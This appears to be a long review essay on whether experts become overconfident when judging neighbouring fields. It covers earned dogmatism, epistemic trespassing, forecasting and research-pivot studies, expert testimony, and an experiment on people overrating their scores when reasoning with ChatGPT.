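The researchers made people feel more or less expert by giving them tests on which they either succeeded or failed. In an NPR segment (WVAS, 2015), Ottati said that people who had just succeeded responded in a more closed-minded way than those who had just failed. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one such experiment, in which 50 people took an easy or a hard quiz online. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.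 Another experiment tested the social norm directly. People who read about a political expert named Jason found his approach to politics more acceptable than did people who read about a Jason without that expertise.

The researchers measured open-mindedness with a questionnaire. In a Reddit Q&A, *Science AMA Series* (Open-Minded_Experts, 2015), Erika Price explained that they had not measured people's willingness to seek out other information because behaviour is harder to measure in large online studies. People who say they are less open to other views may therefore still look up facts, such as a dose.

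Direct replications have supported only part of the original result on earned dogmatism. Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated experiments from the paper and concluded that the effect occurs only with some ways of making people feel expert. If feeling expert generally caused earned dogmatism, the effect should not depend so much on how the feeling arose. The six original experiments are therefore weaker evidence about working professionals than their number suggests.

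In a study of consumers, *When thinking you're good makes you dumber*, Chaney, Trelohan and Moroz (2025) report that people who thought they knew more about a subject were more closed-minded about it, especially if they actually knew little. An expert in a neighbouring field could easily think they know a lot about a subject when they know little. But the researchers compared people's actual and perceived knowledge of a single subject, so they did not test whether closed-mindedness carries over from one field to the next.

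Closed-mindedness can be reasonable in one's own field. Price and her colleague Chase Wilson pointed out on Reddit that experts have often heard the counter-arguments before and are more likely to be right. A cardiologist who dismisses a familiar objection to a heart drug may have good reasons, but if she dismisses an objection to a kidney drug, she may be hearing it for the first time.

People can also be closed-minded without being overconfident. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* reports two studies in which more dogmatic people were slightly less willing to seek information before a decision, although they were no more confident and no less accurate to begin with. Dogmatism explained only 1% to 2% of the variation. The studies measured dogmatism as a personality trait, not as a result of expertise, but they suggest that if expert status makes people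 dogmatic, they should check less often even when they are no surer of their answers.

### Rewards for confidence, and late feedback

An expert with private doubts may still give a confident answer because other people want one. A patient may be reassured by a doctor who names a dose at once, and a doctor who says "I'd have to check" may worry about looking incompetent. People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) concerns an exception.

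If experts overstate their confidence because they have an incentive to sound certain, they should sound surer in front of an audience than they are in private. When an expert privately reports 60% confidence but tells a patient "I'm certain," the problem is that incentive, and teaching her more about her limits may not help.

Late feedback could make experts overconfident even without an audience. If the cardiologist prescribes too much gabapentin, the patient may become drowsy and confused over several days. The family may blame the illness or take the patient to another doctor. The cardiologist then has no reason to be less confident next time. If late feedback is the cause, telling experts promptly whether each answer was right should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

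The political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research fits both ideas. Over 20 years, experts' political and economic predictions were only slightly better than chance, and the more prominent experts did worse. But confidence may have made some of those experts prominent, and many of them were forecasting within their own subject.

### Mars's theory of "transitive expert error"

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) combines familiar vocabulary, professional authority and late feedback into a single theory. Transitive expert error is the mistake of applying reasoning that works in one field to another that looks similar but has different causes.

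On this account, a familiar term reminds the expert of a pattern that has worked well before. The answer comes quickly and feels just like a correct answer in their own field, so they don't feel the doubt that would normally make them check. Stopping to think may not help, because they reason with models from their own field and find better arguments for the same mistake. Their reputation then discourages others from challenging them. Mars expects the error to be most common and most severe when the fields share vocabulary, people want an immediate answer and feedback is slow or unclear.

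Mars's strongest claim is that expertise lowers accuracy as well as raising confidence. Where two fields look alike but work differently, experts in one should do worse in the other than people who know neither. The paper's abstract states this as fact, but it is a hypothesis, because Mars presents no new data and describes an experiment only as forthcoming.

The research that Mars cites does not show that competence in one field misleads people in the next. Mars says a 1974 experiment by Reed, Ernst and Banerji showed that people trained on one problem did worse on another than untrained people. Catrambone and Holyoak cite the same experiment as evidence that people often fail to transfer a solution between dissimilar problems, which means the training didn't help, not that it did harm. Mars also relies repeatedly on a 1999 paper by Pamela Hinds for the claim that experts do not notice when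 they have left their field, but Hinds studied how badly experts predict the time novices need for a task.

Wiley's baseball puzzles are better evidence, but solving them is very different from making professional judgments. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* likewise describes insiders as more prone to inflexible thinking than outsiders, because insiders are constantly exposed to their field's knowledge. An expert in a neighbouring field is partly both, so it is unclear which group they would resemble.

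Mars accepts that experts do better than novices when the underlying structure is the same. This is consistent with Wineburg's historians beating the students even outside their specialism, since historical documents call for much the same skills whatever the period.

### "Transmission" in epidemiology and in finance

Linguists call words that look the same but have different meanings "false friends". One of Mars's examples is "transmission". An epidemiologist uses it to mean the spread of infection between people, while a financial analyst may use it to mean the spread of losses or panic between banks.

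An epidemiologist knows that isolating infected people slows an outbreak. If each infected person would pass a disease to two others on average, and isolation prevents 60% of those infections, each person infects 0.8 others (2 × 0.4) and the outbreak shrinks. The epidemiologist might mistakenly infer that other banks and depositors should stop dealing with a troubled bank until it recovers.

Consider a bank with $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans it has made. It owes depositors and other short-term lenders $85 million, so it has $15 million to spare. If everyone withdraws at once, the bank must pay out its cash and sell its loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80% of their value:

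money raised = $10 million + (80% × $90 million) = $82 million

The bank is now $3 million short. It could have paid everyone if they had waited, so isolating it caused the failure.

A second bank with identical finances may suffer too, even if it has never dealt with the first. If it must value its loans at the new low price, its assets also fall to $82 million, less than it owes. Keeping the two banks apart would not have prevented this. A central bank can often stop such a panic by lending to the troubled bank, which is the opposite of isolating it.

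The comparison with disease is still useful in places. Limits on how much banks lend one another can contain losses if regulators set them before a crisis, much as fewer contacts can contain an infection. A novice might also want to isolate the troubled bank, because everyday talk of "financial contagion" suggests this. The epidemiologist is at particular risk because they have a precise calculation and years of success to support isolating the bank.

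### The 2008 financial crisis as a test case

Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had hired physicists, mathematicians and engineers to price investments and measure risk. These "quants" used mathematics that worked well for physical systems, and terms such as "equilibrium" and "volatility" made markets look similar. But traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour when someone publishes a model of it. When many firms used similar models and tried to reduce their risk at the same time, their selling helped cause a crash that was very unlikely according to those models.

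That is a plausible account of why the models failed, but it doesn't show that training in physics misled the people who used them. Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who helped develop the option-pricing model that Mars discusses, were financial economists. Rating agencies, mortgage lenders and home buyers also underestimated how far house prices could fall, and most of them had never studied physics.

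Other explanations for the crisis don't require anyone to have misjudged the limits of their expertise. Lenders who sold on their mortgages had less reason to care whether borrowers would repay. A quant who knew that the model was unreliable might still have used it to earn a bonus. Some investment banks held about $30 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would wipe out that capital. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created, put much of the blame on weak regulation, excessive borrowing and poor risk management.

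The case also fits Mars's conditions less well than the paper suggests. Mars lists pressure for answers during a crisis as a cause, but the banks adopted the models during the boom years before the crisis. Mars is right that novices would not have built such sophisticated models, but that does not show whether experts or novices judged the same risks better. A better test would compare the losses of physicists and finance graduates who had similar pay, worked at similar firms and could borrow similar amounts.

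### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could recruit epidemiologists and structural engineers who score equally poorly on a test of basic finance. Both groups would answer questions about banking and state how confident they were, then could consult reference material before finalising each answer. Reasoning from epidemiology would give the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The researchers would also randomly vary the conditions listed below.

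| Explanation | What the researchers would change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| General self-view | Whether they call the test "how things spread" or "banking" | Epidemiologists are more confident under the first label but no more accurate |
| Surface similarity | Whether questions use epidemic vocabulary or neutral wording | With epidemic vocabulary, epidemiologists more often give answers that would be right for a disease |
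| Earned dogmatism | Whether they remind participants of their expert status | Reminded participants consult the reference material less, even when equally confident |
| Rewards for confidence | Whether participants answer in private or before an audience | Participants state higher confidence before an audience |
| Late feedback | Whether they mark each answer at once or only at the end | Prompt marking brings confidence closer to accuracy |

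Confidence alone would not show whether people are overconfident because of a general view of their own ability or because the question superficially resembles those in their field. Words such as "transmission" might make epidemiologists feel that the question belongs to their field, which would raise their confidence without changing their answers. The researchers would therefore have to look at which wrong answers people chose.

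To test Mars's strongest claim, they would compare the two groups' accuracy on questions where epidemiology gives the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers get 55% of all questions right. The epidemiologists get 70% right when their usual reasoning works and 40% when it doesn't. That would confirm the claim for the misleading questions, but whether expertise did harm overall would depend on how common those questions were. If they made up a fifth of the test, the epidemiologists would still come out ahead:

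epidemiologists' accuracy = (80% × 70%) + (20% × 40%) = 64%

With these figures, the epidemiologists would do worse overall only if more than half the questions were misleading. The researchers should draw their questions from problems that people in finance actually face, because a test made up entirely of misleading questions would make almost any expert look worse than a novice.

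## When does judging outside one's field work, and when is it justified?

An outsider can do worse than insiders only where the insiders know something useful. In political forecasting, insiders' knowledge helps surprisingly little, and outsiders do about as well. In scientific research, people who move to a new topic usually do worse, yet outsiders have solved problems that company laboratories could not. Philosophers disagree about what experts are entitled to believe and say when they judge matters outside their own field.

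### Forecasters inside and outside their specialty

According to Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasting covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. For a typical question, the experts assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. They made forecasts both within and outside their specialties. A specialist on one region might forecast events in another, for example, so the forecasts outside their specialties were mostly in neighbouring fields.

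Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and for discrimination, which is similar to resolution and means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

Specialists did no better on their own subjects. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that expertise in a subject raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, says that knowing a little about a region might help a forecaster, but knowing a lot could make the forecasts worse. A review of Tetlock's book by the investment research site CXO Advisory reports that experts were about as accurate as "dilettantes", professionals without the relevant specialty, and overestimated the chance of rare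 events by more.

Tetlock's research comes closer to testing the claim about adjacent expertise than the research on overclaiming or diagnosis does, because he recorded both confidence and accuracy for established experts. His result also counts against the claim. If specialist knowledge adds more confidence than accuracy, experts who leave their specialty should lose more confidence than accuracy, and so be less overconfident outside it than inside.

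It would be rash to expect the same in medicine. Tetlock's specialists were not very accurate, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance still occurred. A nephrologist, by contrast, knows facts about drug clearance that reliably affect the correct dose, and a cardiologist who lacks them will get some doses wrong. Despite his results, Tetlock says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that ignoring specialists completely is dangerous.

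The forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their subject. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and others foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to CXO Advisory, people who forecast well in general also did so outside their own areas, so some forecasting skill seems to transfer between subjects. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that researchers still disagree about whether training transfers too, such as whether learning to be well calibrated about poker hands makes someone better calibrated about anything else.

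### Researchers who change topic

Scientists who change topic usually pay for it. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents lay from their authors' previous work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in the new paper with the journals the same author had cited before:

pivot = 1 − similarity between the new citations and the old ones

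Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Suppose a researcher has cited 60 articles from heart journals and 80 from pharmacology journals, and now writes a paper that cites only pharmacology journals. The similarity is 80 ÷ √(60² + 80²) = 0.8, so the pivot is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A paper that cited only kidney journals would have a pivot of 1, the maximum.

Papers had less impact the further researchers moved from their own topic, through neighbouring topics to unrelated ones. Of the papers with the smallest moves, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with only 2.2% of those with the largest. Impact also dropped for researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects weaker researchers changing topics more often.

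A reviewer of an earlier version thought Hill and colleagues had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) also questions their use of journals to stand in for fields and suggests that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty.

Citations measure attention, and a newcomer's good paper may get less of it because nobody in the field knows the author. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looks at applicants to doctoral programmes outside their own discipline, who have no reputation to lose yet. They too faced a penalty in admissions. It was about three quarters smaller if one of their recommendation letters came from someone who published in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. Admissions committees seem to have distrusted these applicants,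 and may have had some reason to, because the pivoters who did enrol were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

Two other studies seem to contradict the pivot penalty. *Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and finds that the further scientists moved from their earlier research, the more their impact improved. But scientists whose early work got little attention have more reason to change direction and more room to improve, so the correlation doesn't show that moving helped them.

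*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that during the rise of deep learning, computer scientists who stayed close to their own earlier work were cited less than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue. The popularity of particular topics accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. An expert who keeps doing similar work while their field changes can end up with expertise in what is now a neighbouring field.

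None of these studies recorded how confident the researchers were.

### Outsiders who solve posted problems

*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) examined who wins when companies post scientific problems for anyone to solve. It covered 166 problems posted on the website InnoCentive by 26 firms, whose own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them and paid a prize, typically about $25,000, for a solution that met their criteria. They declared 49 of the problems solved.

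The researchers then asked entrants how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale where 1 meant inside their field, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. Of the 320 people who gave complete answers, 39 had won. Each step away from a person's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could be close to zero. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working near their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the advantage would reverse at greater distances, because people who felt too far from a problem never entered.

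Winning outsiders tended to bring something that already worked elsewhere. One firm couldn't tell what a particular pathology meant for the toxicity of a product it was developing, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field. Nearly three quarters of winners said their entry drew at least partly on an existing solution. Winners also spent about 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for losers.

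These successes are compatible with outsiders being worse on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm needs a solution that scores at least 80 out of 100. It has 100 insiders, who all think of the same approach and score 60. Of 100 outsiders, 95 misunderstand the problem and score 20, but five know a trick from their own field and score 90:

outsiders' average = (95 × 20 + 5 × 90) ÷ 100 = 23.5

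The outsiders' average is far below the insiders' 60, but every winning solution comes from an outsider. The firm has to read the 95 bad entries, but it can then ignore them. Most real entrants also lost. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions to InnoCentive, 59 won.

An expert who gives advice in a neighbouring field is usually in a different position. The cardiologist writes one prescription, and the patient takes it without a panel comparing the dose with 99 others and discarding the dangerous ones. So what matters is how good an outsider's answer usually is.

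### Ballantyne's case for doubt

Ballantyne thinks that experts trespass far more often than the famous cases suggest, because many questions are hybrids, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Which painkiller to give someone with heart failure, kidney disease and nerve pain is also a hybrid question.

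His argument about such questions runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert answers a question that needs evidence or skills from two fields.
2. She knows that she has expertise in only one of them.
3. Answering without the other field's evidence or skills is not a reliable or responsible way to reach a judgment.
4. She therefore has reason to lower her confidence, unless she has good grounds for thinking that her case is an exception.

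The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A mechanic who has run one reliable five-minute test on an engine can sensibly skip a second test that takes hours, even without knowing what it would show. Ballantyne accepts this but says that the trespasser is in a worse position, because the mechanic has good reason to think that one test is enough, while someone who recognises a question as a hybrid has reason to think that answering it takes more than one field.

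Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is a good reason to ignore astrologers, but outsiders are poor judges of which fields are worthless and often dismiss research they don't understand. Another is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if it did, it would be strange for specialists in several fields to still be arguing about the question.

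Ballantyne expects the most common defence of judging outside one's field to be that skills transfer. A physicist, for example, may think that careful reasoning is the same in every field. Ballantyne cites experiments in which boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But he also cites Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street and failed at similar sums on paper in a classroom. Since a skill can fail to transfer to a new setting, it may well fail to transfer to a new subject.

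He adds that trespassers usually have no track record in the new field, and compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz but has never studied it. We would want to hear the pianist play jazz before believing the claim. General advice such as "consider alternative explanations" doesn't help much either, because someone who lacks background knowledge can't think of the alternatives. Even if the skills do transfer, the expert may still lack the evidence, as the cardiologist does with gabapentin.

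Ballantyne leaves experts two honest options: they can learn the other field, or they can hold firm opinions only on questions their own field can answer. An expert can also speak conditionally. For example, a cardiologist can confidently say, "If the kidneys clear this drug, the usual dose is too high," and she then knows to look up whether the kidneys clear it.

The argument doesn't establish how far people should lower their confidence. A cardiologist would need a record of her answers to know how far her confidence exceeds her accuracy, and if she already doubts herself, she may not need to lower her confidence at all. The argument also applies only to people who realise that they are trespassing, and Ballantyne expects that many trespassers won't. Joshua DiPaolo, another philosopher, argued in 2021 that an expert's evidence about her own unreliability cannot fully explain what is wrong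 with trespassing.

### When fields overlap

A more direct reply to Ballantyne is that experts are justified in crossing into other fields more often than he allows, because competence comes in degrees and fields overlap, with some lying wholly inside others. On this view, training in one field gives a person some competence in neighbouring fields, and they may speak on questions within the overlap with as much authority as that competence supports.

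Suppose a nephrologist recommends a kidney transplant, and the cardiologist in charge of the patient decides against it because the patient's heart is too weak for the operation. The cardiologist has overruled a specialist on the treatment of kidney disease, but her reason is about the heart, and nobody in the hospital is better placed to judge that. Hospitals would work badly if doctors treated every such decision as suspect.

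Ballantyne could accept much of this. He defines fields by their questions, so if the cardiologist has the evidence and skills to answer this question, it already belongs to her field. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether experts should first have to justify crossing a boundary, as he thinks, or whether colleagues should welcome them until something goes wrong, as his critics think.

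The welcoming approach seems right in a team, because a nephrologist who hears a mistake about kidneys can object. It is riskier for someone working alone. According to the reply, experts may judge within the overlap. But they still have to work out where it ends, and the evidence on specialists who pull cases towards their own field suggests they can get this wrong. A cardiologist who adjusts digoxin for kidney patients every week has real competence in kidney dosing. That competence might lead her to recognise that gabapentin needs a similar adjustment, or to assume that she already knows what the adjustment is.

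### Is it enough to say "this is not my field"?

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues that experts who testify outside their field should make clear that they are not speaking as experts when listeners may well assume they are. In *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, Satta (2022) presents Gerken's argument as having two main premises. Without that clarification, their testimony makes it harder for listeners to form true beliefs, and it is wrong to make this harder for people when one could easily avoid it, as experts can by adding a short disclaimer.

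One of Gerken's examples is a meteorologist who studies the composition of the atmosphere. A local news station interviews her about global warming and asks about its effects on marine life. Satta agrees that a disclaimer may be a sensible remedy in this case. In Gerken's other example, a psychologist who specialises in colour vision testifies in court and comments on the defendant's troubled social environment. Satta argues that this witness should not answer, even with a disclaimer.

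He gives two main reasons why a disclaimer would fail in court. After listening for hours, jurors are more likely to remember that the court presented someone as an expert than which of the expert's remarks came with a disclaimer. The rules of evidence also normally limit expert witnesses to matters within their expertise, so when a judge allows an answer, jurors have reason to think the witness is qualified to give it, even if the witness says otherwise.

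Satta illustrates the stakes with the Texas trial of Curtis Weeks, an HIV-positive prisoner who spat at a guard in 1988. The jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, but saliva does not transmit HIV. The prosecution's witnesses on HIV included a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own. Both testified that a person could catch the virus from being spat on.

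The jury convicted the defendant even though the surgeon had admitted in court that she had no formal training in infectious diseases. This gives Satta's view only weak support, because the prosecution also called an infectious-disease physician, who put the risk at "low but certainly not zero", and the jurors may have relied on him.

That physician is the most interesting witness on neighbouring fields. Satta thinks he may have trespassed slightly, since he treated infectious diseases but had no record of research on HIV. He told the court that the virus had grown in 3 of 55 tests of saliva. He knew most of what was relevant, but the defence's witness, who ran a research programme on HIV, had to supply the fact that changed the answer, which was that HIV in saliva is inactive.

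Satta treats trespassing as a matter of degree. The further witnesses stray from their expertise, the less reliable they tend to be, but the easier they are to spot. Any juror can see that a psychologist is not a virologist, but few would notice the gap between treating infections and studying HIV. Witnesses from closely related fields may therefore make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch.

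### Who draws the boundaries?

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that someone has to decide who counts as a trespasser, and that this is usually decided by people already in the field. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith replies that Dawkins had made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and asks why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists.

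Smith worries that a group can claim a subject without the expertise to justify the claim, which he calls "epistemic squatting". His examples are string theory and a school of American macroeconomics whose members, he says, promoted one another's work although their models bore little resemblance to reality. In both cases, much of the effective criticism came from scholars in adjacent fields. On this view, experts in adjacent fields are best placed to expose a field's mistakes, because they know enough to follow the arguments and don't depend on the field's approval.

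Smith also thinks trespassing has benefits that Ballantyne ignores. He argues that outsiders propose more novel solutions, force insiders to improve, and feel less pressure to agree with a consensus. In one study he cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough that people would wear it, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. His best example of someone breaking a consensus is the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic, against official guidance, that masks were useful.

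The boundary objection is strong against anyone who equates expertise with credentials. Ballantyne instead defines expertise as having enough evidence and skill, and a whole profession could lack both. But outsiders still need some way to tell a real field from a group that claims a subject without the evidence and skill to judge it.

The argument from benefits has the same weakness as the contest results. People remember the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics and forget the many outsiders whose ideas went nowhere. Smith partly acknowledges this when he contrasts Tufekci with the cranks who played down the virus. Most of the benefits he lists require outsiders only to propose ideas. An inline skater can suggest a better harness for roofers without being sure it will work. Challenging a consensus is the exception, because an outsider who gave up as soon as the experts disagreed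 would never change the experts' minds.

### When an outsider may judge

These positions all leave room for outsiders to judge when something other than their own confidence can catch a mistake. The simplest case is an answer that people can check before they act on it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that the solution had to come from astronomy, but the winner was John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. It didn't matter that he was an outsider, because others could test whether his clock kept time at sea. Smith makes a similar point about chemistry, where a real expert can produce a result that others can repeat, and contrasts it with literature and religion, where it is much harder to say what would count as a test.

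Fast feedback helps an outsider over time, by giving her a track record. A cardiologist who doses 50 kidney patients, measures the drug in their blood and corrects her mistakes is gaining demonstrated expertise, and eventually she is no longer an outsider on that question. Political forecasters rarely get such clear feedback, which may be why the specialists among them gained so little from their knowledge.

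Help from an insider can replace both. Ballantyne compares this help to a right of way across someone else's land. He says that if a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has better grounds for believing it. He admits that outsiders may struggle to tell whether their colleague is typical of the field. The colleague must also be willing to disagree, so an AI assistant could fill this role only if it would tell a confident doctor that she was wrong.

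Courts offer few of these safeguards. Jurors can't test a claim about saliva themselves, and they get no feedback before the verdict. The other side may call an expert from the field, as Weeks's lawyers did, but the jurors must then decide whom to believe. Courts therefore have good reason to be stricter than hospitals or laboratories about experts judging outside their field.

The cardiologist's question about the dose is one of the easy cases. Gabapentin's prescribing information lists doses by kidney function, so she can check her answer in a minute, before the patient takes anything. She also avoids trespassing if she follows the table, because Satta doesn't count accepting someone else's testimony as judging the matter oneself. Whether gabapentin is the right painkiller for this patient is a harder question that dosing tables don't cover, so she should call the nephrologist about it.

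## Does working with AI make people overrate their own performance?

People who work with an AI assistant often overrate their performance, but it is less clear that the assistant causes this. In the best-known experiment on the question, people who worked without AI overrated themselves by about as much.

People may overrate the answers they reach with an AI assistant's help, or what they could do alone. For a cardiologist, the first error matters when she acts on an answer, and the second when she decides whether to ask for help next time. Most studies measure only one of these errors.

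### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which later appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first study, 246 adults in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test, which require logical reasoning but no knowledge of law. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering.

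After each answer, participants moved a slider between "unsure" and "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly using the AI. The researchers subtracted each person's actual score from this estimate.

Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier group of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help. The ChatGPT users therefore scored about 3.5 points higher than the earlier group and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount (the paper rounds these figures to three and four, respectively). Nobody scored above 16, which is lower than the participants' average estimate.

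Study 2 offered extra pay for accurate self-estimates, in case people had not bothered to think about them. It also included its own group without AI, which makes it the more informative study.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average self-estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 246 people with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, 245 people with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
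| Study 2, 207 people without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In Study 2, the people with ChatGPT scored higher and estimated their scores higher by nearly the same amount, so the overestimate was no larger. That doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Koch also says the gap between self-estimates and scores widens with AI. Study 1 does suggest this, because the norm group had only about half as much bias, but those people took part in a different study. The comparison within Study 2 is better, but the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

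The slider ratings from Study 2 are kinder still to ChatGPT. They averaged about 85 out of 100 with it and 75 without it. If we read them as percentages, we can compare them with the share of problems each group solved:

with ChatGPT: 85% − 67% = 18 percentage points too confident

without AI: 75% − 49% = 26 percentage points too confident

These figures are rough because a slider from "unsure" to "certain" is not quite a probability scale. Both groups were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the right one only about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

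Much of the overestimate may have come from overrating ChatGPT. Before seeing any problems, participants in Study 1 expected to solve 16.0 with its help. Afterwards, they thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 on its own, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it 100 times. They overrated ChatGPT by about four points, slightly more than they overrated their joint performance. Someone who copies ChatGPT's answers and believes it gets 17 right will report a score of about 17.

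About 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, and Aalto University reports that most rarely sent it more than one message per problem. The researchers logged 11,944 messages in Study 1, about 2.4 per problem, so a minority must have sent many more.

### Why the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanished

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. The raw averages still resemble the effect, since the lowest scorers in Study 1 overrated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. The researchers' claim depends on a statistical model that separates bias, a tendency for everyone to guess too high, from noise, a lack of information about one's own skill that pulls guesses towards the middle of the scale.

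The model gives each person a skill level, which determines the share of problems they solve. It then derives the share they think they solved from

perceived skill = (skill + bias) ÷ noise

It uses the normal curve to convert both skill and perceived skill into shares of problems. If noise is 1, everyone's guess is too high by the same amount on the skill scale. If noise is above 1, weak performers overrate themselves more, and strong ones may underrate themselves. For the norm group, the researchers estimated a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78. For the ChatGPT users in Study 1, they estimated a bias of 0.45 and noise of 1.01. Putting those numbers into the model gives these guesses:

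| True score | Guess with the norm group's values | Guess with the ChatGPT users' values |
|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 20 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 16 out of 20 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, weak performers overestimate their own performance and strong performers underestimate theirs, but both overestimate when they use ChatGPT. Study 2 gave a similar result, with noise of 1.53 in the group without AI and 1.13 in the group with it. The researchers couldn't distinguish the 1.13 from 1.

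One likely reason is that ChatGPT gave most people similar answers. More than half of the participants in Study 1 scored 14, 15 or 16, so there were few differences in skill for their self-estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" rather than removing the effect. They didn't test the ChatGPT users without ChatGPT, so "skill" in their model means skill with the assistant. We don't know whether poor reasoners are more overconfident than good reasoners when both have the same help.

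### Knowing about AI without knowing the subject

Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire, which covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who rated their technical understanding higher overrated their test scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. That accounts for about 4% of the differences in how much people overrated themselves. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no relation to actual scores. Critical appraisal and practical use had weaker links to overrating, and three of those four correlations could easily be chance.

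Like adjacent expertise, AI literacy may raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy, because it is knowledge of the tool rather than the task. A software engineer may know exactly why chatbots invent facts, and feel well equipped to use one for a question about gabapentin, but not know that patients with failing kidneys need a different dose.

The resemblance is limited, though, because the questionnaire measured self-perceived expertise, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their logic. The researchers could have checked this by giving the questionnaire to the group without AI, but they didn't. If technical understanding went with overestimation in that group too, ChatGPT would explain little of the link. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't show that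 one causes the other.

Knowing a neighbouring subject can help someone answer questions directly, as when a cardiologist answers some questions about kidneys. Knowing how ChatGPT works doesn't solve a logic problem, but it should help someone predict how often ChatGPT will get one wrong. Surprisingly, people who claimed to know how ChatGPT works were, if anything, worse at estimating their own scores.

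### What a better model would change

The participants used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which solved 68% of the problems on its own. If a newer assistant solved 19 of the 20 problems, people who copied its answers and still guessed that they had solved 17 would underrate themselves by two points. So whether people overrate or underrate themselves may depend on whether the assistant is less or more accurate than its reputation suggests.

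No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment with a 2026 model. Koch, who reviewed research up to March 2026, treats the experiment as the central study and calls for replications in coding, writing, clinical reasoning and workplace decisions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, the leading ones from 2025. In the study, 57 people with little biology experience worked on difficult biology problems, sometimes with access to these models and sometimes with only the internet. People with AI were more confident throughout, but they were also more accurate. When they said they were 100% sure, their answers scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for people without AI. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the group with AI was less so.

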